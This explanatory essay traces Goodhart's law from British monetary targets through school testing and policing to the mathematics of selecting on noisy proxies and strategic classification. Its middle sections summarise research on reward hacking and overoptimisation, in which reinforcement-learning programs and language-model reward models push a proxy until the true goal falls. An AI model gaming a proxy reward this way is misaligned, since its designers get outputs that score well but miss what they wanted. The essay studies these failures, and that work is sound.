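# How measured proxies displace goals in algorithmic systems

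## What Goodhart's law says and when it applies

According to Goodhart's law, a number that has reliably tracked something tends to stop tracking it once people try to use the number to control that thing. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, stated the law in a 1975 paper on monetary policy. Schools, police forces, universities and the builders of machine-learning systems have since had the same problem, because they too can seldom observe what they want and instead act on a figure that stands in for it. The best-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, is not Goodhart's and covers much more than he claimed.

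### Broad money in Britain

For most of the 1960s, British governments gave little attention to the quantity of money in the economy. An official inquiry, the Radcliffe Report of 1959, had dismissed it as an unreliable guide, and ministers restrained credit by putting ceilings on bank lending. The International Monetary Fund, from which Britain borrowed repeatedly in that decade, assumed instead that the amount of money people want to hold depends in a stable way on their incomes and on interest rates. If that is right, a government that controls the growth of money has some control over total spending and prices.

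The Bank of England set up a group in 1968 to test the assumption. The historian Duncan Needham recounts in *The 1981 Budget* that the group reported in 1970 that the relationship was fairly stable and that money moved before incomes did. Goodhart was the report's principal author. Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the relationship held for both narrow money (M1) and broad money (M3), a wider total that includes interest-bearing deposits.

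The Bank used this finding as one argument for a reform called Competition and Credit Control, published on 14 May 1971. *Competition and credit control* (2015), Goodhart's later reflections on the episode, describes a decisive break with direct controls, in which the authorities would abolish lending ceilings and rely on interest rates. In March 1972 the Chancellor accepted an unpublished target of about 20 per cent growth in broad money over the coming financial year. The Bank's economists had used its equations to calculate that money would have to grow by 20 per cent to accommodate the Budget's aim of 5 per cent real growth without a significant rise in interest rates. Broad money grew by 27 per cent that year. By December 1973, when ministers gave up the policy in practice, it had grown by 72 per cent.

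This was far more than the equation could explain from incomes and interest rates. Goodhart attributes much of the gap to the reform itself. It freed banks to compete for deposits, and they offered such high interest rates that some borrowers could arguably profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. This increased broad money without any extra spending. Critics blamed lax policy instead, and Needham stresses that the Prime Minister, Edward Heath, resisted the higher interest rates the scheme needed. The relationship for narrow money held up throughout.

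Oil prices, inflation and a property crash could have upset any economic relationship in those years, but Goodhart noticed that, across countries, the relationship that broke down worst was almost always the one for whichever aggregate the central bank had chosen to guide its policy. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he stated this as a law: "Any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." In *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry he wrote and a banking blog reposted, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

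That modesty seems right, because central banks had tended to pick the aggregate with the best record so far, and a series chosen for its past fit will often fit less well afterwards by chance alone. In Britain, the target also arrived within a year of a reform that changed how banks competed, so we cannot separate the effect of targeting from the effect of deregulation.

In March 1980 Margaret Thatcher's government published four years of declining target ranges for broad money as its main weapon against inflation, although the Bank of England had warned that there was no clear relationship between the two. By that summer broad money was growing at an annual rate of 16 or 17 per cent, against a target range of 7 to 11 per cent. M0, the narrowest measure, had been shrinking in real terms since mid-1979. Policy was therefore much too loose as measured by broad money but very tight as measured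 by M0. Output fell by 5.9 per cent in the recession of 1979–80, and Needham attributes this mainly to misconceived monetary policy, with oil prices and the 1979 Budget as lesser causes.

### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

Goodhart's sentence describes a relationship between two quantities that collapses when someone tries to use it for control. The measure itself can remain sound, as M3 did in 1973, when it was still a tolerable count of bank deposits but was no longer informative about spending. Economists usually connect this with the Lucas critique, the argument that people change their behaviour when a government changes its policy, so relationships estimated under the old policy no longer hold. Goodhart thinks his law is somewhat more general because the authorities have incentives too. Officials who have set a target may change their own conduct, or overlook manipulation by the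 people they regulate, in order to announce a success.

In 1976, Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and the more apt it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell counted these as two laws. The second, which concerns damage to the activity being measured as well as to the indicator, has no counterpart in Goodhart's sentence.

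Campbell's police example shows both effects. Some American police departments came under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solved. Officers could raise it by not recording complaints, or by recording them only after solving them, which made the statistic unreliable. Campbell also cites research by Jerome Skolnick on plea bargaining, in which a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries. Skolnick believed that many of these confessions were false. The pressure to raise the clearance rate had therefore also changed who was punished and for how long.

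Campbell took his evidence seriously, though he described it as mostly anecdotal. One comparison, from Chicago, comes close to a natural experiment. The vote count had elaborate safeguards and the census had almost none, yet people distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census. Campbell thought this was because votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions.

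The familiar slogan comes from *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was restating an idea from the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin, who had attached Goodhart's name to it. Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less the grade distinguishes one student from another. A shared expectation is enough to cause this, even without corruption or a policymaker relying on an equation. Of the three formulations, only Strathern's makes failure sound certain. Goodhart wrote that regularities "tend to" collapse and Campbell that distortion grows with use, so both leave room for a target that works tolerably well.

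Whether Goodhart or Campbell came first is mildly disputed. Campbell's best-known statement appeared a year after Goodhart's, but Jeff Rodamar has traced earlier versions to 1969, and Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, accept that Campbell arguably has precedence. They also observe that people use the term "Goodhart's law" so broadly that its meaning may now be ambiguous.

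### A school and its test scores

A fixed vocabulary removes some of that ambiguity. The *goal* is what a person or institution wants to achieve, whether or not anyone can measure it. A school, for example, might want its pupils to leave able to read well, handle numbers and think for themselves. A *construct* is the quality that a measure is supposed to capture, such as pupils' learning in mathematics. The construct differs from the goal because even a perfect test of mathematical learning would leave out most of what the school wants.

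Schools cannot observe learning directly, so they test students. The test score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal or a construct. It becomes a *target* when rewards, decisions or training depend on it. In *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard*, Manheim (2016) says this happens when someone makes the score a condition of graduation. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard a person, institution or algorithm selects for high values of the proxy. A head teacher who bases staff pay on the scores applies much more of it than one who only glances at the results each summer.

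Turning a proxy into a target matters even if the test and the pupils stay the same, and Manheim attributes this to the difference between predicting and intervening. Grades in one statistics course predict grades in the next, because learning the first course's material raises both. The correlation is enough for a forecast, but someone who wants to improve results in the second course can't ignore its cause, because marking the first course more generously would raise grades without teaching the students anything more. Learning is only one of many causes of a test score, and a teacher under pressure can work on the others, for instance by showing pupils how to substitute each multiple-choice answer into an equation until one fits, so that they never need to know how to solve it.

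Strong pressure can produce much cruder results. In an experiment in Texarkana in the United States, private contractors taught disadvantaged children and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors were teaching the answers to specific items on the final test. They replied that the agreed goal was, by definition, a higher score on that test. Campbell, who reported the case, still thought achievement tests might well be valuable indicators where teachers aim at general competence, but he objected to making the scores the aim of teaching.

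### Thermostats and smallpox

Some measures stay good after they become targets, and if none did, most management would be hopeless. In *Goodhart as epistemologist*, Dan Davies argues that Goodhart never meant that every measure fails once it is targeted and, given his job at a central bank, could hardly have meant it. A thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections is a very good guide to whether a campaign to eliminate smallpox is succeeding. Many central banks now target inflation itself, and Davies thinks their problems with it are different in kind from the ones Goodhart encountered.

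On this reading, the law is about making policy using proxies for the hidden state of a complicated system. (Davies gives the British aggregate as M0, whereas it is broad money in Goodhart's and Needham's accounts, but the difference doesn't affect his argument.) He advises targeting what one cares about rather than something one believes is related to it, even if the related thing is much easier to measure. He would therefore call "teaching to the test" a failure to test for the outcomes one wants.

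One problem with this advice is that even Davies's good examples involve a recorded figure. A campaign against smallpox works from reported cases, and a district officer who fears for his job can leave cases out of the report, much as Campbell's police officers left out complaints. Davies acknowledges that choosing the right target does not guarantee success, and that gaming is a wider and more complicated problem. A bigger problem is that a school has no equivalent of the smallpox count. Better tests would bring the proxy closer to learning, but none of them will produce a number for "able to think for themselves". The scope objection therefore succeeds against the slogan, but the law survives as a warning about proxies. That warning matters more when the gap between the proxy and the goal is wider and when people push harder to improve the proxy.

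Giving up measurement doesn't solve the problem either. Davies used to ask people who supported affirmative action in university admissions but opposed quotas three questions. How can you claim to care who gets in if you never measure it? How can you claim to care if you measure it and then do nothing? And if you measure it and act when the figures are unsatisfactory, how does that differ from a quota? He admits that the argument is not fully general and that he was being annoying on purpose. The last question is the weakest, since a university can investigate a low figure without committing to a particular number. The second is much harder to answer. A school that tests its pupils every year, sees that a third of them cannot read, and changes nothing has a poor claim to care about reading. Any organisation too big for one manager to keep track of will have to use numbers to decide some of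 its actions.

### Three kinds of failure

People use the name "Goodhart's law" for at least three different troubles, which call for different remedies.

A proxy may lose its link to the goal, as when test scores rise without any gain in learning. An almost pure case is the British "corset", a scheme first imposed in 1973 to penalise banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast. Banks moved lending to places the broad-money figures did not cover, such as overseas branches and the market in commercial bills, and the scheme's designers knew that the improvement in the statistics was cosmetic. After the government scrapped the corset in June 1980, broad money jumped by 5 per cent in one month. Evasion is only one way a proxy can lose its link to the goal, and Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish several.

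A measure can also stay accurate while the thing it measures changes. Suppose a school cuts history and music to make room for mathematics practice, and its pupils do get better at mathematics. The scores are correct, but the school has changed, and parents who liked it as it was will find nothing wrong with the test. Sociologists use the term reactivity for such changes in behaviour under measurement.

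The remaining problem is with the goal itself. Teachers who have worked towards scores for long enough may come to see high scores as the purpose of education, a shift that the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. In other cases, nobody may have stated the goal in the first place. When Britain published its first target for broad money in July 1976, the declared aim was to fight inflation. But one Bank of England director had argued internally for a public target because it would put "a tighter rope round the Chancellor's neck" and so help to restrain public spending. Whether the government ought to spend less was a political question that no study of how well broad money predicted inflation could have settled.

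## Why selecting on a proxy loses the goal even when nobody cheats

A proxy can lose its link to the goal even when everyone is honest and nobody reacts to being measured. An imperfect measure and hard selection on it are enough. The proxy can be written as M = G + e, where M is the score, G is the goal and e is the error, or everything that makes the score differ from the goal. In a university entrance test, G might be an applicant's mathematical ability and e the luck of the day, such as a good night's sleep or a question the applicant happened to have practised. A university that admits the highest scorers gets people who are high in ability, high in luck, or both, and it cannot tell which from the score alone.

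### Four variants

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways in which optimisation breaks the relationship between a proxy and a goal: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

The regressional variant follows from the formula. Selecting for high M selects for high e as well as high G, so the goal falls short of the score on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is often not the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable because any inexact measure diverges from the goal at the top of its range.

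In the extremal variant, selection leads into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. A wind gauge may read too low in winds above its design limit, so a formula that predicts storm damage well from ordinary readings will fail for the highest ones. A formula can also fail when the gauge is perfect. Someone who fits a straight line to data from a narrow range may not notice that the true relationship is a curve, and selecting for extreme values then leads to where the line is most wrong. *Embedded Agency* relates the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and treats the extremal variant as harder to anticipate because the system's behaviour changes sharply.

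The causal variant arises when someone acts on the system instead of only choosing from it. A planner who uses wind measurements to site windmills may put so many in one area that they slow the wind, and the measurements no longer apply. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even if the planner understood everything correctly. They add that coaching students in exam technique may raise marks on two tests yet make each test a worse predictor of the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes another case, in language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a scoring model may learn to reward length, and selecting on its scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

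Only the adversarial variant needs a second party, someone with different aims who learns what the proxy is and exploits it.

The post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects to this grouping, arguing that regressional error doesn't seem to be what the original law was about and that including it makes the term very broad. As a complaint about the name, this is fair. British broad money became uninformative because banks and borrowers changed what they did, whereas regressional error affects any imperfect measure, even if nobody reacts to it. But in both cases, the people who relied on the number end up disappointed.

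Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* offers a rival scheme that sorts failures by what the decision-maker got wrong. The first kind of mistake is about which things cause which. Drug developers long targeted amyloid plaques in the brain as a suspected cause of Alzheimer's disease, but the plaques may be only a symptom, in which case removing them might not help. A decision-maker can also have the causes right but the shape of the relationship wrong, or misjudge how random influences behave, for example by assuming that very severe accidents are much rarer than they are. Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants include no separate category for mistakes about randomness, though much of the mathematics depends on such mistakes.

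### Two worked examples

Suppose that ability and luck are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 1.41. The top 1 per cent of any normal distribution is, on average, about 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the top 1 per cent of applicants have an average score of about 3.77. Ability and luck contribute equally to this score, so these applicants have an average ability of about 1.88.

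The score therefore overstates the gain by a factor of two, and a university that could observe ability directly would have reached 2.67. Still, the admitted applicants are far better than average, and stricter selection makes them even better.

Suppose instead that the test measures ability perfectly for 999 of every 1,000 applicants, but a fault in the marking software adds 100 points to the score of the remaining one, chosen at random. In a large pool of applicants, the two tests compare as follows.

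| Applicants admitted, by score | Average ability with ordinary luck | Average ability with the rare fault |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Top 1% | 1.88 | 2.43 |
| Top 0.1% | 2.38 | 0 |

The faulty test does better in every row except the last. One in a hundred of its top 10 per cent has a faulty mark, as does one in ten of its top 1 per cent. Everyone in the top 0.1 per cent has a faulty mark, and these people are a random sample of all applicants, so selection has no benefit. This is called overoptimisation, which means pushing a proxy past the point at which the goal stops improving or gets worse. The university would have had little warning, since a random check of 100 scripts would have about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong.

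*Embedded Agency* calls the regressional variant the easiest to beat and recommends Bayes' rule, the standard formula for combining evidence with prior knowledge. When the error is ordinary luck, applying the rule means halving every score. This corrects the university's expectations but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the university still admits the same people. The rule works much better when the error is the rare fault, because a university that knew about the fault could subtract 100 from the absurd scores and recover everyone's ability exactly. Applying the rule is hard because the university has to know how the error behaves.

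### How the tail of the error decides the outcome

The tail of a distribution is its far end. A normal distribution has a thin tail, which means very large values practically never occur. In a heavy-tailed distribution, they are rare but not negligible. One common kind is a power law, under which doubling the size of an error always divides its frequency by the same number.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyze how several kinds of tail affect the goal, mostly assuming that goal and error are independent. They consider smaller and smaller top fractions of candidates by score, and track the goal's average value and its correlation with the score within each fraction.

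If luck follows a normal distribution, large strokes of luck become scarce so quickly that each one-point rise in a university's pass mark removes a larger share of weak applicants than of strong ones. The average ability of those admitted therefore keeps rising. The correlation between score and ability among the top scorers fades, but very slowly. In the worked example, it is 0.71 for all applicants and about 0.30 within the top 1 per cent. An admissions tutor who looked only at the admitted students might conclude that the test was nearly useless, even though it had selected for ability.

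An exponential distribution of luck has a thicker tail, and the chance of having at least one more point of luck is the same however much an applicant already has. Once the pass mark exceeds the highest possible ability, raising it further removes the same share of the remaining applicants at every level of ability, so the average ability of those who pass stays the same. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a weak Goodhart effect, in which more selection is useless but harmless.

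Under a power law, luck worth 1,001 points is almost as common as luck worth 1,000. Being a point better therefore hardly helps an applicant clear a very high pass mark, and those who clear it come to resemble the applicants as a whole. If ability has an upper limit, the average ability of those who pass rises at first as the pass mark goes up, then falls back to the average for all applicants. Along the way, the correlation between score and ability among those who pass turns negative, which El-Mhamdi and Hoang call a strong Goodhart effect. This happens because weaker applicants need more luck to pass, and under a power law those who need more luck also tend to overshoot by more.

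If the goal also has a power-law tail, the effect of selection depends on whether its tail or the error's is heavier. If the goal's tail is heavier, extreme scores mostly reflect extreme merit, and the proxy gets better as selection gets stricter. If the error's is heavier, selection eventually does harm, though perhaps only when it is very strict. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical cases, the strong effect appeared only at around the top one in four million.

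In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved results for errors that are independent of the goal, without assuming one formula for the tails. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the average goal value among the selected items approaches the population average as selection gets harder. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

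Even a high correlation between proxy and goal does not show how hard it is safe to select, because that also depends on how the errors are distributed. For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule under which a correlation of 0.9 justifies selecting nothing narrower than the top 49 per cent, and a correlation of 0.99 nothing narrower than the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule would be far too cautious for a test with ordinary luck, where a correlation of 0.71 was enough for harder selection to keep helping.

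### When the error depends on the goal

Independence is a convenient assumption, and Kwa and colleagues think that real proxies violate it. They give a neat example of the consequences. Imagine a test that is perfectly accurate for very weak and very strong applicants, but noisy for everyone within one standard deviation of the average. The noise has a thin tail and averages zero at every level of ability, so the test is unbiased. Yet nearly all the extreme scores come from middling applicants with extreme luck, and however hard the university selects, average ability approaches 1 instead of growing. (The paper prints this limit as 0, a slip that doesn't affect the point.)

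Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied two forms of dependence between goal and error. In one, the two jointly follow a normal distribution, and dependence changes little. As long as the goal varies more than the error, harder selection raises the goal without limit, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among top scorers falls to zero. They call this combination benign.

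In their other case, which is much worse, the goal can't fall below zero, the error is heavy-tailed, and large errors occur mainly where the goal is low. Selecting for high scores then selects for large errors, and therefore for low values of the goal, so the goal's average falls towards zero, its worst possible value. If the error were independent of the goal, that average would only return to the population average. The goal's average falls faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter, so heavier tails are not always worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi did not work out what happens when the goal is also heavy-tailed.

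Routine checks of the mean and variance of a proxy's error may not reveal that selecting on the proxy will harm the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but extreme errors are most likely where the goal is worst. In this case, selecting on the proxy lowers the average goal without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a program that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The goal was the user's satisfaction, calculated with the correct drift. The measure used to choose between versions of the program was right about the user's underlying taste and wrong in only one number, which set the drift too low. Across 100,000 randomly drawn versions, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version that did best on the measure scored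 61,099 on it and only 986 on the goal, while the best available version would have scored 56,539 on the goal. They caution that so simple a model is not compelling evidence about real recommendation systems.

### Proxy rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Its designers have to write the reward down or estimate it, so in practice it is a proxy for what they want. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often the true reward first rises and then falls as a program gets better at earning the proxy reward.

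They used small artificial worlds: grids, a grid with a cliff, branching trees, and random networks of states. In each, they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended it with the other in varying proportions to produce ten proxies. They expressed the distance between two rewards as an angle, which is zero if both rank all policies (rules for choosing actions) in the same order. They varied the optimisation pressure by changing how strongly the program favoured the best action over a random one. They then scaled true reward from 0 for the worst policy to 1 for the best, and recorded how far it had fallen from its peak by the time the pressure reached its maximum.

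The true reward dropped in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, which yielded 30,400 data points. Karwowski and colleagues call the effect pervasive, which seems too strong when about four in five experiments didn't show it. The percentage also depends on how they sampled their worlds and proxies, so it is not an estimate for real systems. The experiments do show that the effect can occur without an adversary or a heavy-tailed error, since the rewards in these worlds all lay within fixed limits.

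Their explanation is geometric. Each policy corresponds to a point that records how often the program takes each action in each state, and the possible points fill a many-dimensional solid with flat faces. The proxy reward rises in one direction through this solid and the true reward in another. Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees. Eventually training reaches a face and has to move along it in whichever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true reward. Every further face forces another turn, and after each turn the proxy rises more slowly.

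This suggests a rule for early stopping. The designers set an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. During training they track how much proxy reward they gain for each unit of change in the program's behaviour, and they stop when this gain falls below sin θ times the steepest gain the proxy allows. If the limit is 30 degrees, they stop when the gain falls below half the steepest. Past that point, further training would lower at least one reward that, given the limit, could be the true one.

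The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss is high because the rule guards against the worst case, and so stops even if most of the possible true rewards would have kept rising. The rule also relies on the designers' estimate of θ. If the real angle is larger, the result can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly for situations where avoiding a drop is essential.

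### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, also conclude that limited optimisation can be safer, but their argument is based on measuring information. They compare a program that perfectly maximises a proxy reward with a policy chosen without any knowledge of the world or the designer's wishes. A robot with random controls falls over, which is useless but harmless, while an extremely capable robot that maximises a badly specified reward may rearrange the world into something nobody wants.

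Marklund and colleagues' main theorem sets a minimum on how much information about the designer's preferences a proxy must contain if a perfect maximiser is to stay above a chosen safety threshold. The minimum is roughly the number of bits needed to identify one acceptable outcome, multiplied by the number of acceptable outcomes the designer would have to list, since any one of them may turn out to be unattainable. For a program that maintains a company's software, they imagine terabytes for each outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes.

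A weaker optimiser needs far less information from the designer. Under a mild condition, however little information the designer supplies, some proxy optimised with a limited amount of pressure will beat the ignorant policy. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' Law. Their proof shows that such a level of pressure exists, but not how to find it.

The theorem's most questionable assumption is that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of any other. But people do generalise. An engineer who has rejected one plan because it would black out a city will reject similar plans too. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to clusters of outcomes that share a value, and argue that the requirement could still be enormous. However, they still treat the clusters as independent of one another, so the result is more worrying for new situations, where experience is a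 poor guide, than for familiar tasks.

### What the models assume

All these models assume a true goal G that has a single value for each option and stays fixed during selection. This is reasonable for mathematical ability but much less so for everything a school wants for its pupils. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that even one person rarely has the coherent preferences these models need, and that people disagree about what widely shared values such as truthfulness require. They also argue that because nobody can write G down, nobody can know the tail of the error or locate the breaking point in advance. They consider harmful overoptimisation a plausible default for general-purpose AI and call for a limit on how far developers optimise it.

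These arguments conflict. If no coherent G exists, the difference between M and G is undefined, and the theorems cannot show that optimisation will harm the goal. Not knowing the shape of the tail is also no evidence that it is heavy, although Maier and colleagues give a separate reason to expect so, which is that a proxy for complex preferences leaves many things out and the error can grow along any of them. It is also possible to learn something about the error. Karwowski and colleagues suggest using costly expert judgement to estimate the angle between proxy and true reward. The university with the faulty software could have found the problem by reading its ten highest-scoring scripts instead of a hundred random ones.

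Most of the theorems about tails describe the limit as the selected fraction approaches zero. A university that admits 100 of its 1,000 applicants is far less selective than one in four million, but a program that searches through millions of options may be that selective. The models of selection also treat the applicants as a fixed pool. Real applicants find out which test counts and prepare for it, so the distribution of e depends on the university's admissions rule.

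## How people respond to being scored

A lender that wants to predict who will repay usually trains a model on past borrowers, who did not know that anyone would study their phone calls or count their bank accounts. The lender then uses the model on new applicants, some of whom know what raises their score. Even if the past borrowers did nothing to manipulate their data, the new applicants no longer behave like them.

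Students may retake an entrance test or pick easier classes to raise their grades, and borrowers may open or close credit cards, as *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) notes. In Colombia, local officials learned the formula that decided who qualified for a welfare programme, and the manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget, according to research cited in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020).

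### A model of gaming

Nearly half a century after stating his law, Goodhart co-wrote a paper on what it implies for machine learning. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) describes a hypothetical statistician who fits a model to unmanipulated data and publishes it. The next group of people see the model and alter their features before the statistician scores them.

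In the simplest case, the score is a constant plus each feature multiplied by a slope, b. Changing a feature by an amount a takes effort (c/2)a², which grows faster than the change itself, and a higher c makes every change harder. The change adds ba to the score. The person's net gain, ba − (c/2)a², is largest when a = b/c, because any further change takes more effort than it adds to the score. The score therefore rises by b²/c for each feature, or by the sum of the squared slopes divided by c across all features. The effort equals half of that rise.

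Suppose two features have slopes of 0.8 and 0.1, and c is 1. The score rises by 0.64 + 0.01 = 0.65. The first feature's slope is eight times as large as the second's, but it produces 64 times as much inflation, so gaming concentrates on the features with the largest slopes.

If everyone faces the same cost of gaming, all scores rise by 0.65 and the ranking stays the same, so the statistician can repair the damage simply by subtracting 0.65 from the constant. But anyone who then stopped gaming would end up 0.65 below their honest score, so everyone keeps spending 0.325 to stay where they were. Hennessy and Goodhart call this an inefficient equilibrium, in which the manipulation is both wasteful and futile.

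The main model assumes that gaming is equally hard for everyone, and the problem gets worse when it isn't. For example, one applicant might have an honest score of 1.0 and a c of 2, and another an honest score of 0.8 and a c of 1, where a higher c means gaming is harder. The first gains 0.325 and ends at 1.325, while the second gains 0.65 and ends at 1.45, so the weaker applicant now ranks higher. Subtracting the same amount from both scores can't restore the order, and the statistician seldom knows who finds gaming easy.

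### Ridge, lasso and a manipulation-proof score

Statisticians already have reasons to keep slopes small, since a model with large slopes may be fitting accidents in its training data. Ridge regression limits the sum of the squared slopes. Lasso regression limits the sum of their absolute values, which usually sets many slopes to zero. With quadratic costs, gaming inflates a score in proportion to the sum of squared slopes, so a ridge limit of t holds the inflation to t/c. Lasso fits a different cost, which stays near zero until a feature has changed by about one unit and then rises so steeply that people hardly change it further. In the example, the inflation would then be 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9.

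Both methods thus give some accidental protection against gaming, but no warning of it. Statisticians usually choose the limit by cross-validation, which means testing the model on parts of the training data that they held back. Hennessy and Goodhart point out that this test fails to detect the bias, because the held-back data is as free of gaming as the rest.

They propose a more direct remedy, in which the statistician takes a candidate set of slopes and works out how each person in the training data would have altered their features in response. The statistician substitutes these altered features for the original ones, checks how well the candidate predicts the real outcomes, and searches for the candidate that predicts best. When the cost of a change depends on its absolute size, this procedure leaves the slopes unchanged and lowers the constant, as above.

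When the cost depends on the percentage change, the slopes fall instead. Hennessy and Goodhart think this case fits company accounts better, presumably because a million pounds of invented sales is easier to hide in a large firm than in a small one. With c at 1, a slope of 0.8 falls to about 0.525. People then inflate the feature by 52.5 per cent, which brings the effective slope back to 0.8 (0.525 × 1.525).

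The procedure works only if the statistician knows how much effort it takes people to game each feature. It also does nothing about the effort that people waste. A planner who counted that effort would penalise large slopes more heavily than a statistician who cares only about accuracy. Averaging several models reduces the waste a little, because it spreads the reward over more features. If two equally game-able models use entirely different features, averaging them halves the effort people put into gaming.

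### Strategic classification

Admissions and loan decisions are usually a yes or a no rather than a number. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models such decisions as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting people, and the Contestant may then alter his features to meet it. Both players know how much money or effort each change would take. The Jury wins if its decision matches what the Contestant deserved before he changed anything. Computer scientists now use the paper's title as the name of the field that studies this problem.

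Hardt and colleagues start from the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school used this to choose pupils, parents could buy books nobody reads. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and families will buy up to 40 to secure a place. A threshold of 100 then admits homes that started with only 60. A threshold of 140 admits only homes that started with at least 100, but a family that already owned 100 must now buy 40 more. The school would reject a poorer family that owned 100 and can afford only 20 more. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) cites earlier research that found that rules built to resist manipulation can burden people unequally.

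How hard it is to find the best rule depends on the costs. If they resemble the cost of books, where only the starting point and the end point matter, Hardt and colleagues have an efficient algorithm that gets as close as one likes to the best possible accuracy. They proved that for costs in general, even finding a good approximation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Their method also beat a standard classifier on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, even with little gaming and only a rough estimate of the spammers' costs.

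### Stable and optimal models

In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the broader idea of performative prediction, which covers any model whose use changes the data it is meant to predict. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) treats strategic classification as a special case. A model is *stable* if it is the best fit to the data its own use produces, so that retraining leaves it unchanged. It is *optimal* if no other model would have a smaller error once people have responded. A model can have either property without the other.

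Suppose one feature equals an applicant's quality exactly, and quality has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Half the applicants cannot alter the feature. The others have a c of 0.5, so they raise it by 2b. If the statistician sets the constant so that the average score is right, the average squared error is (1 − b)² + b⁴. The first term is the error from relying too little on an informative feature, and the second is the error from the gap in scores between applicants who can alter the feature and those who can't.

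| How the statistician chooses the slope | Slope | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Best fit to honest data | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stable | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Optimal | 0.59 | 0.29 |

The slope that perfectly fits data without gaming does no better in use than giving everyone the same score. The optimal slope is 0.59, but it is not stable. People game so little at that slope that the feature becomes more trustworthy, so a statistician who retrained the model on the new data would raise the slope to 0.74, which would encourage more gaming. Keeping the optimal slope therefore means choosing not to use information that is clearly available.

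Only some organisations can commit to that. Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information* gives Google's search results and government targeting of benefits as cases where a single designer could. Lenders who compete for borrowers using credit scores can't easily do so, and they end up at the stable point.

Retraining does not always produce a stable model. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, simulated a rule with three features and a population in which a random half found gaming ten times as hard as the rest. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 in use. Retraining made the rule alternate between giving heavy weight to the feature that was easiest to game and nearly ignoring it. After a thousand rounds, the error in use was 8,401 in one round and 1,101 in the next, although the error on the training data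 was below 2 in every round they report. A rule that anticipated the gaming had an error of about 7 both on its training data and in use. They chose the parameters to show an extreme case, so errors this large are not typical, but an organisation that checked its model only against its latest data would have missed the problem.

### A field experiment in Kenya

The same three researchers then tested the idea on real people. At the time, about 27 per cent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan from a "digital credit" service, which bases lending decisions on how applicants use their phones. Borrowers had begun to work out the rules. One fraudster used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals for months, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

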